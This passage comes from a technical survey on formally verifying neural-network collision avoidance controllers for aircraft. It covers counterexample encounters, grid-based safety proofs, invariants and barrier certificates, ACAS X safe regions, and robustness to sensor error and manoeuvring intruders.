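Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, suspect the same discontinuity. They trained many networks to imitate the tables of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, and the typical error rate was far higher for HorizontalCAS, which has two angles among its inputs. The evidence is mixed, because VerticalCAS also has about 75 times as many training points per network, which could also explain the difference, and in the final selection HorizontalCAS had errors at only 0.35% of the grid points, compared with 2.2% for VerticalCAS. They propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which change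 smoothly when the intruder passes behind, but leave the experiment to future work. Retraining the prototype this way and replaying the fourth encounter would test the explanation directly.

### Collisions that the controller causes

The tail chase is the most troubling of the four. A fast intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from its path. If the controller did nothing, the aircraft would miss each other by 4,260 ft. Seven seconds into the encounter, the controller commands a right turn, and over the next 54 seconds it turns the ownship almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path.

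The controller contributes even more in the third encounter. The aircraft start at different altitudes and reach the same altitude after 75 seconds. Without any turns, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds and been about 56,000 ft apart when they reached the same altitude. Instead, the controller holds the ownship in a right turn for 70 seconds, which brings it within 500 ft of the intruder when their altitudes match.

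The risk ratio can hide such cases because it counts the NMACs that a system causes together with those it fails to prevent. If the system prevents thousands of collisions, a handful of new ones hardly changes the ratio, and a designer who sees an excellent figure has no reason to suspect them. Bak and Tran identify this as a danger of this commonly used measure. Designers can easily identify such cases among the collisions that a simulation finds by replaying each one with the controller switched off. If the aircraft then miss each other, the controller caused the collision.

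### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast ownship alone. They limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and halved the grid sizes for position and speed. The smaller squares cover the collision zone with 16 cells instead of four, and the total is

$$16 \times 4 \times 24 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 3{,}686{,}400.$$

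This time the proof succeeded, because no cell led back to a permitted starting state. The whole run took about 32 minutes. The slowest cell took 63 seconds, but the average was below a tenth of a second of processor time. The result covers every heading and every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. Bak and Tran knew of no earlier proof about these networks that let all the operating conditions vary. The same search took about a minute when the speeds were fixed at those in the earlier HorizontalCAS proof.

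When Bak and Tran lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed again. The rounded controller was still safe in level flight, but not when the vertical separation changed. Refining the grid then led them to the original networks' collision at 964.1 ft/s, which is third in the table. The final separation of 498.5 ft is only 1.5 ft inside the limit, and they note that the controller seems able to have avoided the collision if it had stopped turning right a few seconds earlier. The proof also failed when they restricted the intruder to low speeds and left the ownship's speed free. That attempt produced the encounter with the intruder at 390 ft/s.

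The proved range has little practical use, because nearly all the speeds at which the rounded prototype is provably safe are higher than the standardised system has to handle. According to Christensen and colleagues, the standards for ACAS Xu allow ground speeds of up to 600 knots (1,013 ft/s), only slightly above 1,000 ft/s (592 knots).

### What the restricted proof leaves out

The proof applies to the rounded controller. With this grid, rounding can shift the intruder's position by up to 125 ft in each direction, the heading by up to 0.75 degrees and each speed by up to 25 ft/s. The original networks may issue a different advisory wherever such a shift crosses a boundary between advisories, and nobody has shown that these differences are harmless.

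The once-a-second checks leave another gap. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 2,400 ft/s are inside the NMAC zone for only 0.42 seconds, so more than half of such collisions would begin and end between two checks. Head-on closing speeds are highest when the ownship is fast, which is the speed range where the proof holds.

The standard technique that Bak and Tran point to would close this gap by enlarging the sets before the search. How much larger they must be follows from the speeds. A check always takes place within half a second of the closest approach, and in half a second the aircraft move at most 1,200 ft relative to each other. Any NMAC between checks therefore leaves them within about

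$$\sqrt{500^2 + 1200^2} = 1{,}300 \text{ ft}$$

of each other at some check, plus a few feet for the turn. A search that starts from all states within that distance would need seven or eight times as many cells, or perhaps four hours on the same server. It might well fail, however, since the controller may pass other aircraft at 1,000 ft, which is safe but inside the enlarged zone.

Bak and Tran's proof also has a gap in how it treats altitude. It covers two kinds of encounter. In one, the aircraft fly level and $\tau$ is zero throughout. In the other, $\tau$ falls by one every second, and the encounter ends when it reaches zero. But aircraft that cross in altitude at a relative climb rate of 25 ft/s stay within 100 ft of each other vertically for eight seconds. During that time, $\tau$ remains at zero and the aircraft may still be closing in. A collision in the fifth second belongs to neither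 kind, so the proof does not rule it out.

Arithmetic errors are a smaller worry. Bak and Tran rightly say that running a network avoids the numerical problems that affect verifiers, but the search still uses linear programming to handle its sets, and they mention numerical problems at the edges of those sets.

None of these gaps weakens the four counterexamples. Anyone can replay them from the published starting states, and each ends with the check showing the aircraft less than 500 ft apart.

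### Flying the rounded controller, and later work

If the proof covers only the rounded controller, engineers could install that version in the aircraft, an option Bak and Tran recommend considering for certification. A network that receives rounded inputs behaves like a large table, so the search works for any size or type of network, and they expect only a small loss of performance. Although rounding makes a proof possible, the rounded prototype also collides over the full operating range, and a finer grid only makes it more like the unsafe original. Engineers would have to correct the advisories before they could prove the controller safe.

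Christensen and colleagues have since built controllers that round in flight. Their "Safety Net" runs the network on every grid state in advance and stores each state where it disagrees with the original table, together with the correct advisory. In flight, the program rounds the state to the nearest grid point, uses the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise runs the network. For HorizontalCAS, it takes up 4.76 MiB and returns an advisory in about 20 microseconds on a desktop processor. It agrees with the table at every grid state, which is an advantage over the bare networks. This agreement does not rule out collisions, because if the table steers two aircraft together from some starting state, the Safety Net will too.

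Work on repairing the prototype has aimed at single outputs. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) retrains the networks, in 34 cases, on counterexamples to property 2, whose failures the developers had already judged acceptable. The training data were not available, so the repair uses the original network's scores as its standard everywhere else, which would tend to preserve the turn in the tail chase.

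The closest thing to a replication is a paper by Sheikhi and Bak, which shares an author with the original study. They found about eight collisions in a million random level-flight encounters with all the variables free, compared with 11 per million in the 2022 simulations. They also caution that rounding may not work for controllers with more inputs.

Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues returned to forward analysis in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*. They use the verifier nnenum to find the possible advisories at each step and a program called Verse to compute the next set of states. The intruder in their analysis never reacts. Verse uses simulations to estimate how far neighbouring paths can spread, so its guarantee is statistical, and the sets are probably, but not certainly, large enough. Such a result supports confidence in a chosen scenario but could not replace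 the failed proof.

Bak has continued to work on rounding in a project that began in August 2023. The project aims to replace an AI component with an approximation that performs similarly and is easier to verify, according to its summary on CPS-VO (2023), a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. In *CAREER*, a poster about the project, Bak (2024) restricts the goal to controllers with few inputs. He plans to store sets as decision diagrams, which can describe shapes with dents and holes. The 2022 program used star sets, which can't describe such shapes, so it had to split a set whenever the networks ruled out part of it.

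Unsafe advisories have also been found in a network for vertical manoeuvres. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports a case in which the network followed an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more with one to descend at the same rate. The study compared the network's advisories with a region of states from which safety can be maintained for unlimited time, rather than following encounters second by second forward or backward in time.

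## Can collisions be ruled out without tracing every encounter?

Forward and backward searches both follow encounters second by second, and the number of sets they have to handle can grow at every step. An *invariant* avoids most of that work. Let $I$ be the set of starting states, $U$ the set of collision states, and $s \to s'$ any step that the controller and the aircraft can take. An invariant is a set of states $S$ with

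$$I \subseteq S, \qquad S \cap U = \emptyset, \qquad (s \in S \text{ and } s \to s') \;\Rightarrow\; s' \in S.$$

In words: every encounter starts inside the set, the set contains no collision, and no permitted step leads out of it.

Each condition concerns at most one step, but together they cover unlimited time. An encounter starts in $S$, so after one step it is still in $S$. The same condition then applies to the new state, so the encounter is in $S$ after two steps, and so on. Since it never leaves $S$, and $S$ contains no collisions, it never reaches a collision. For aircraft, a step has to include all the motion between two advisories, or a collision could still happen between checks.

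Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS also ended with an invariant, since no step led out of their final list of cells. They had to trace the encounters to find it, whereas an engineer who can write down a suitable set from the physics only has to check the conditions.

### A car that can always stop

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, with a gap $d$ between them. Its controller chooses ten times a second between braking at 5 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is $v^2/(2 \times 5) = v^2/10$, or 40 m at 20 m/s. The set $S$ contains every state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. None of these states is a collision, if stopping exactly at the obstacle doesn't count as one.

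Braking never leads out of $S$. The gap shrinks by $v$ metres per second, and the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant. Accelerating is another matter. From 20 m/s, the car covers $20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 2.01$ m in a tenth of a second and reaches 20.2 m/s. From there it needs $20.2^2/10 = 40.80$ m to stop, so the gap at the start must be at least 42.81 m. At any speed, the controller may accelerate only if

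$$d \;\ge\; 0.1\,v + 0.01 + \frac{(v+0.2)^2}{10}.$$

The controller is therefore safe if it brakes in every state of $S$ that violates this inequality. This is a property of single outputs, the kind a network verifier checks, and checking it doesn't require tracing the car's path. Unlike properties that a controller could satisfy while still weaving into a collision, this one is derived from the equations of motion.

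*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, uses a similar car-following controller as its running example. They point out that the safety of a cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. A proof with a fixed horizon covers only trips that end within that horizon.

### Invariants written as functions

Engineers often describe an invariant by a function $B$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, $B = d - v^2/10$. If the system with its controller moves according to $\dot x = F(x)$, then $B$ is a *barrier certificate* if it is at least zero on all starting states, negative on all collision states, and satisfies

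$$\nabla B(x)\cdot F(x) \;\ge\; -\alpha(B(x))$$

in the set and just outside it. The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes along the motion, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the set, $B$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may only fall slowly, and at the edge not at all. With $\alpha(B) = \gamma B$ for some positive constant $\gamma$, it follows that $B(x(t)) \ge B(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t}$, which never becomes negative.

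A *control barrier function* leaves the controller open. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define it for systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, by the condition

$$\sup_{u}\;\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(B(x)).$$

This requires only that some allowed input keeps the system in the set. The car's $B$ satisfies it everywhere, because braking is always available, and yet a controller that ignores the brake will crash. A proof about a particular network therefore needs the further step of showing that the network chooses a suitable input. (A filter that overrides bad inputs during operation is another way to use such a function.)

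### States with no way out

At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, the car hits the obstacle whatever its controller does. Aircraft can also be in states from which a collision is unavoidable, so the safety claim has to exclude those states. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two aircraft that fly head-on at the same altitude and are already too close for any flyable advisory to help. Control theorists call the set of states from which a collision can be avoided the *viability kernel*.

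It can be computed by elimination. Start with $K_0$, all states that are not collisions, and repeatedly discard the states from which every action risks leaving the set:

$$K_{n+1} = \{\, s \in K_n : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } K_n \,\}.$$

When a round discards nothing, the remaining set is the kernel. For the car at 20 m/s, the first round removes gaps below 1.975 m, the distance the car covers in a tenth of a second of hard braking. After ten rounds the limit is 17.5 m. After 40 rounds, which cover the four seconds the car needs to stop, the limit reaches 40 m and stays there.

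Computers usually calculate the kernel on a grid, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Bhave and Khound (2026) point out in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*. They computed a kernel for a simple vehicle on a grid with 81 points in each of three variables, or about 530,000 points. The same resolution for a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need about $8 \times 10^{22}$ points.

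A smaller invariant inside the kernel also gives a valid proof, but only for the states it contains. When the motion is simple, as with the car, people can find a good invariant by hand.

### Safe regions for climbs and descents

When aircraft avoid each other only by climbing or descending, the problem is simple enough to rule out collisions without tracing every encounter. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the region of states in which following each ACAS X advisory prevents every near mid-air collision (NMAC). They studied the version for large crewed aircraft, which uses a lookup table, not a neural network. They assume that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder's climb rate is constant, and that the pilot complies within a set delay and with a minimum acceleration. Since the horizontal motion is then a straight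 line, every encounter reduces to a head-on one in a vertical plane.

Suppose the ownship receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft/s) or more. The *nominal trajectory* is the laziest permitted response. The ownship accelerates upwards at the minimum rate $a$ until it reaches the target rate $v_{lo}$, then keeps to that rate. If its climb rate is $v$ at first, and the intruder flies level, its height gain after time $t$ is

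$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac12 a t^2 & \text{until it reaches } v_{lo},\\[2pt] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

An intruder at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $h$, closing at speed $r_v$, is in the safe region if

$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \;\text{ or }\; h - h_n(t) < -100,$$

with distances in feet. In other words, whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder is more than 100 ft below. A pilot who climbs harder than the advisory demands only ends up higher, so one trajectory stands for infinitely many.

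With $a$ equal to a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s², an ownship that starts in level flight climbs 100 ft in about 5.6 seconds if the pilot reacts at once. If the intruder is at the same altitude and the closing speed is 800 ft/s, the advisory is safe when the intruder is more than about 4,900 ft away.

Jeannin and his co-workers proved the regions correct in differential dynamic logic, a formal language in which a program can contain both decisions and differential equations. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step of such a proof. With $L$ for the safe region, the theorem has the form

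$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow \big[\big((\mathit{advisory};\,?L \,\cup\, \mathit{skip});\; \mathit{acc};\; \mathit{motion}\big)^*\big]\;\mathit{nocol}.$$

The brackets mean "after every possible run of this program", and the star means the program may repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either keeps its current advisory (*skip*) or issues a new one, but only if the state passes the test $?L$ for the new advisory. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies with the advisory, the aircraft move, and no collision may occur. The region $L$ is the invariant, since an encounter in the safe region of its current advisory stays there for as long as the pilot follows that advisory.

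A longer version of the theorem allows for a delay before the pilot responds, during which the ownship may accelerate the wrong way, up to a limit. The same allowance for delay applies to "clear of conflict", an advisory that requires no action from the pilot. In their 2015 study, Jeannin and colleagues count this advisory as safe if some other advisory would still be safe one second later.

### The regions against the ACAS X table

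The researchers could use these formulas to test the table without simulating any encounters. At each grid point, they looked up the table's advisory and evaluated the formula for that advisory's safe region. They counted the point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed.

The 2015 comparison covered 648.6 billion grid points, of which 15.2 billion, or 2.3%, were counterexamples with a three-second pilot delay. The other 97.7% include states for which no advisory passes, so they are not all safe. In the 2016 study, Jeannin and colleagues restricted this check to about 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and again found roughly 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of that smaller total. The whole comparison took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

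In one counterexample from 2015, the ownship climbs at 3,000 ft per minute while the intruder, 1,200 ft higher and 4,000 ft away, descends at the same rate. If both carried on, they would cross in altitude and pass about 1,000 ft apart vertically. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the ownship levels off and passes within 67 ft vertically of the intruder. The cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft meet, and the developers began improving it.

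ACAS X could resolve many of the other counterexamples by changing its advisory later. The safe regions require that an advisory remain safe even if the pilot follows it forever, and the developers found this too strict. Early in an encounter, the system is designed to favor a mild advisory, or none, because it can still issue a stronger one later.

The 2016 study therefore introduced *safeable* advisories, which are either already safe or can still be made safe by a later advisory. The test computes the highest and lowest paths the ownship can fly before the next advisory takes effect, then checks whether the strongest climb or descent available at that point would avoid the intruder. This condition had between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, down from about 15 billion.

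In one of them, the table makes a mistake that no later advisory can correct under the model's assumptions. The intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and 1,500 ft away, and both are descending, the intruder faster. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent, but the strongest descent ACAS X can command is 2,500 ft per minute, and the intruder is descending at 3,000 ft per minute. If the system had advised a climb at the start, the aircraft would have avoided each other.

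The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of danger. For a pilot with almost no freedom to deviate, it fell from 266 million to 32 million when the delay before responding rose from zero to five seconds. The slower pilot is no safer; the count fell because a longer delay creates more states in which no advisory passes, and by definition these are not counterexamples.

The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so an advisory can fail the test and still be harmless. The comparison covers only grid points, but ACAS X interpolates the scores between them. The 2015 study gives an example where the best advisory between grid points is not the best at any of the surrounding points. Jeannin and his co-workers therefore call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification.

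### Networks against the regions

A verifier can check a network's outputs between grid points. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) applied the safeable regions to VerticalCAS, the open-source system for climbs and descents. They trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each has six layers of 45 neurons, which makes it larger than the VerticalCAS networks in the cell-based proof.

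The researchers first had to adapt the regions to the networks' inputs. The networks' inputs include the time until the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally, but not the distance or the closing speed, so the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft then stay that close indefinitely. They divided the ownship's climb rate into 100 narrow ranges and replaced the parabolas with straight segments, so that any error would be towards calling a state unsafeable. Reluplex then searched each piece for a state in which the network gives an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists.

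The 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine processor threads and produced 3,957 counterexamples, about 9.4% of the queries. Two-thirds of the counterexamples involved "clear of conflict". Some of these were plain errors, in which the network raised no alert although a collision was imminent.

Other counterexamples came from the requirement itself. In some states, the region where only a climb works and the region where only a descent works meet at a single point. To pass, the network must switch advisories exactly there, and a trained approximation will always be slightly off. Using finer straight segments didn't help, and in a separate run with five levels of detail, Julian and colleagues found 1,476 counterexamples at every level. They proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, so that the network wouldn't have to switch at an exact point, but they had not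 yet shown that this weaker check still guarantees safety.

### From a proved model to a proved network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer turned this kind of check into a general theorem. Their method takes a proof in differential dynamic logic about a permissive controller, one that may choose any action meeting certain conditions. From the proof it derives a formula that states which outputs are acceptable in each state. A verifier then has to show that

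$$\text{state in the invariant} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{network's output acceptable}$$

for every input. If it does, the network never does anything that the permissive controller could not have done, so the original proof applies to the network too, for unlimited time.

The formulas, like the car's, contain squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' tool therefore encloses each curve between straight lines, divides the input space into pieces with linear conditions, and passes these to the verifier nnenum. A naive division could have produced up to 39 trillion queries for the aircraft problem, but the researchers group the queries so that only about 19,000 are needed.

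Some of the counterexamples that nnenum returns exist only because of the straight-line approximation. To remove them, the tool tests the exact, curved condition in the small region around a counterexample. It can do this because a ReLU network is linear within each on-off pattern, so one linear formula can replace the whole network in that region. Without this step, one of the two successful proofs would have failed.

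Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer tested eight VerticalCAS networks the same size as those in the 2019 study, using the strict safe regions and an intruder in level flight. The checks ran on a laptop processor and covered relative heights up to 8,000 ft and times to conflict between 6 and 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
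| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The tool took a long time on the unsafe networks because it lists every region with a counterexample. Finding the first one took between two minutes and an hour and a half. A complete list helps developers much more than single points do, whether they retrain the network or add a fallback for those regions.

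The two proofs do not show that VerticalCAS is safe, even against level intruders. When one of the safe networks issues a new advisory, another network takes over a second later, and six of the eight networks failed the check. The check also leaves out "clear of conflict", so it can't detect a network that fails to alert when it should, which was the most common fault in the 2019 study. The researchers also found counterexamples for the two safe networks when intruders climb or descend.

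They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average, but the check proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

### Letting a network propose the invariant

Few systems have a known safe region, so researchers train a second network to serve as the barrier function. Its training penalises positive values on collision states, negative values on states known to be safe, and violations of the barrier inequality. In the usual loop, a verifier searches for states that violate these conditions, the engineer adds them to the training data, and training resumes. The network is only a candidate barrier function until the verifier finds no violations anywhere.

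Verifying a barrier is harder than verifying an ordinary network property, because the inequality contains the network's gradient, multiplied by the equations of motion. Vertovec and colleagues compute linear bounds on the gradient layer by layer. By the chain rule the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and they bound each product of two uncertain quantities $p \ge \underline p$ and $q \ge \underline q$ by multiplying out $(p - \underline p)(q - \underline q) \ge 0$:

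$$pq \;\ge\; \underline p\, q + p\,\underline q - \underline p\,\underline q.$$

With the lower limits fixed, the right side is linear in $p$ and $q$. The program splits any region where the bounds are too loose, as in branch and bound. The method handles larger barrier networks than verifiers that work with the exact nonlinear formula. It also allows neurons with smooth activation functions, whereas earlier methods based on splitting worked only with ReLUs. It is still limited by network size and the number of state variables.

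Complete proofs so far are for small systems. In 2024, Teuber and his colleagues knew of no complete proof for a continuously moving system under a learned controller more complex than a single linear layer. The *cersyve* certificates that verifiers proved in the 2026 competition are for systems with at most six state variables that move in discrete steps.

Bhave and Khound handled systems with up to 12 state variables, but without a full proof. They trained one barrier in coordinates relative to a single obstacle, so that a valid barrier would apply to any map of obstacles without retraining. For two of their three systems, a point mass with direct control of its acceleration and an aircraft that moves in a vertical plane, they drew small boxes of states at random and tried to prove the inequality on each. For the third, a quadrotor, they only evaluated the inequality at random states near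 the edge of the safe set.

| System | State variables | Checked | Inequality holds | Recoverable fast starts inside the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 4 | 1,583 boxes | 99.62% | 71% |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 1,431 boxes | 97.20% | 47% |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Single states | 99.98%, or 99.06% at hover | 47% |

These percentages are estimates from samples, as Bhave and Khound say, so they have the weakness of any test by sampling. For the point mass, the proved share rose from 35% to 99.6% as the boxes became 80 times narrower. But it cannot reach 100%, because the inequality is false at about 0.04% of the sampled points. Covering the whole range would also take at least 400 billion boxes of the smallest size.

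The last column counts starts in which the vehicle is close to an obstacle and moving towards it fast, but could still avoid a collision by braking alone. For the two flying vehicles, the learned set leaves out more than half of these starts. A barrier can therefore be correct wherever it applies and still exclude many states from which a collision is easy to avoid.

### When the check fails

A failed check may mean that the controller is dangerous or that the invariant was badly chosen. Suppose an engineer had chosen "the gap is at least 30 m" for the car. This set contains no collision, but a car that stops safely 10 m from the obstacle leaves the set, so the check fails even though nothing is wrong with the controller. The single switching point for the VerticalCAS networks is a subtler case of the same problem.

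Replaying a counterexample helps to tell the cases apart. If the replay ends in an NMAC, the controller is unsafe from the state where the replay began. In one replay by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, the aircraft have an NMAC six seconds after an unsafe reversal. The engineer may still have to search forward or backward to find out whether any encounter with a permitted start reaches the state where the replay began. If the replay ends safely, the engineer learns little, because a different response by the pilot might still lead to an NMAC.

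Finding good invariants takes a lot of expert work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method for deriving explicit formulas for the safe regions automatically. Jeannin and colleagues had derived their formulas by hand because general algorithms would have taken unreasonably long. They proved safety for a version of each region stated with "for all times", then proved that version equivalent to an explicit one. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits that example and shows that safety carries over easily from one form to the other.

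The proof can at least be reused for later versions of ACAS X and other systems with vertical advisories, because the safe regions do not depend on the table and express speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) extended the regions to cover intruders that manoeuvre.

The 45 prototype networks command turns, so these regions do not apply to them. No collision-free invariant can cover the full operating range, because it would have to contain the starting states from which Bak and Tran found collisions, and therefore the collisions that follow. An invariant could still exist for a fast ownship, where their proof covers only the rounded controller. If one does, a network verifier could check the original networks against it without rounding.

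## What if sensors, pilots, intruders or the computer depart from the model?

A safety proof shows that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs if the aircraft move and respond as the model describes. Bak and Tran's proof for fast ownships assumes exact sensors and an intruder that flies straight. The safe regions for climbs and descents assume that the pilot complies. If a real encounter violates one of these assumptions, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover that encounter, which may or may not end in a collision.

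Engineers can widen the model by replacing an exact value, such as zero sensor error, with a range and proving the claim for every value in it. This makes the proof harder, because each new range adds encounters in which the controller has to avoid a collision. If the range is so wide that no controller could avoid a collision in the worst case, engineers can instead assign probabilities to the departures from the model and prove a limit on the chance of a collision.

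### Sensor readings within a margin

The car that approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s may accelerate only if the gap is at least 42.81 m. Suppose its range sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m and its speedometer by up to 0.5 m/s. A reading of 20 m/s may then mean a true speed of 20.5 m/s, for which the minimum gap is 44.91 m, and the true gap may be 1 m shorter than the reading. The controller is therefore safe if it accelerates only when the measured gap is at least 45.91 m. This extra margin makes the car brake in some states where it could safely have accelerated.

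A neural network has no such simple formula, so a program has to look for the most harmful error in every state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this by computing a safety margin for each state. Let $l(x)$ be positive if state $x$ is safe and zero or negative if it is a failure, as with the distance to an obstacle. The controller $\pi$ receives $x + e$ instead of $x$, where the error $e$ stays within fixed limits. The margin is

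$$V(x,t) = \min_{e(\cdot)}\; \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(\xi(\tau)),$$

where $\xi$ is the path that starts in $x$ at time $t$ under the controller and the error signal $e(\cdot)$. If $V(x,0)$ is positive, no sequence of errors within the limits can lead from $x$ to a failure before the horizon $T$. The errors may change from moment to moment, always in the most harmful way.

The program works backwards from the horizon, much like the dynamic programming behind ACAS X. At each state it finds the allowed error that lowers the margin fastest,

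$$\min_{e}\; \nabla V(x,t)\cdot f\big(x, \pi(x+e)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the motion. For a simple controller, it can solve this exactly. For a neural network, the verifier α,β-CROWN first computes an interval that contains every output the network can give for readings within the limits, and the program then assumes the worst output in that interval. The result is pessimistic but sound, apart from the numerical error of solving the equation on a grid, which a strict proof would also have to bound.

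One of the test systems is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a short formula turns them into steering commands. Lin and colleagues based the error limits on the network's errors on simulated runway images. With limits wide enough to cover 99.68% of those errors, the aircraft was safe from its starting position for all 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the original steering formula failed, but versions with other coefficients passed.

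If the network made one estimate per second and its errors were independent, the remaining 0.32% would put at least one error beyond the limits in about 6% of 20-second runs. Most of those runs would probably end well, but the proof does not cover them. It also does not cover real cameras that make larger errors than the simulated one.

The other test system is a rover that drives among obstacles in the dark at 1 m/s. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction until the rover turns on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues took a controller stored as a grid and compared their method with 10,000 random simulations from every grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states, even though their estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs. This is probably because random errors tend to cancel out, while the worst sequence keeps pushing the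 rover the same way. The researchers then used the margins to calculate how long the rover can drive safely before it needs its lights.

A neural network that imitated this controller had a larger region of possibly unsafe states, partly because it imitated imperfectly and partly because the verifier's intervals were loose. In a simpler task with one obstacle, the method still did better than NNV 2.0, which moves sets of states through time. NNV's unsafe regions were 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds because of the wrapping effect.

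These vehicles have only three state variables. The prototype has five continuous inputs, so with 100 grid points for each, every network would need a grid of 10 billion points. Collision avoidance advisories also switch abruptly, so a small error can turn strong left into strong right. The HorizontalCAS proof failed for this reason when Julian and Kochenderfer added sensor error.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

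No margin is wide enough to include an intruder that is faster than the ownship and trying to hit it. Let both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at speed $v_o$ and the intruder at a higher speed $v_i$, and let the intruder's pilot always point straight at the ownship. If $\beta$ is the angle between the ownship's heading and the direction directly away from the intruder, the distance $\rho$ between them changes at the rate

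$$\dot\rho = v_o\cos\beta - v_i \;\le\; v_o - v_i \;<\; 0.$$

The ownship can delay a faster, pursuing intruder longest by flying directly away, but the gap still closes. If the ownship flies at 1,000 ft/s and the intruder at 1,200 ft/s, an intruder that starts 60,760 ft away comes within 500 ft in about five minutes at most, whichever turns the controller commands.

This argument assumes that the intruder can turn instantly. Real aircraft cannot, and a slow ownship can sometimes dodge a faster intruder by turning inside it. Even so, a guarantee of safety must assume some limit on what the intruder can do. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) acknowledge in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that no ownship can be sure of escaping an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. They looked for limits under which the ownship can always escape.

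They treat the encounter as a *hybrid game*, in which two players make separate decisions while both aircraft move continuously. In each round, the system issues an advisory that passes the safe-region test, the ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration $a_o$, and the intruder's pilot picks an acceleration $a_i$. The theorem has the pattern

$$\forall\,\text{safe advisory}\;\; \exists\, a_o\;\; \forall\, a_i:\;\; \text{no NMAC},$$

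repeated for any number of rounds. The order of the choices matters. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship has to choose without knowing $a_i$, and the intruder may then change its mind as often as it likes.

Suppose the intruder can accelerate up or down by at most $c$, and the advisory is to climb. A winning strategy for the ownship is to accelerate upwards at $a_{lo} + c$, where $a_{lo}$ is the minimum that the safe region assumes. The acceleration relative to the intruder is then

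$$a_o - a_i \;\ge\; (a_{lo}+c) - c \;=\; a_{lo}.$$

The ownship climbs at least as fast relative to the intruder as it would if the intruder flew steadily, so the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues still apply if the advisory refers to the *relative* climb rate. For this strategy, the ownship must be able to accelerate at $a_{lo} + c$ or more. If $a_{lo}$ and $c$ are both a quarter of gravity, it must accelerate at half of gravity, twice what designers expect of a pilot after a first advisory to climb.

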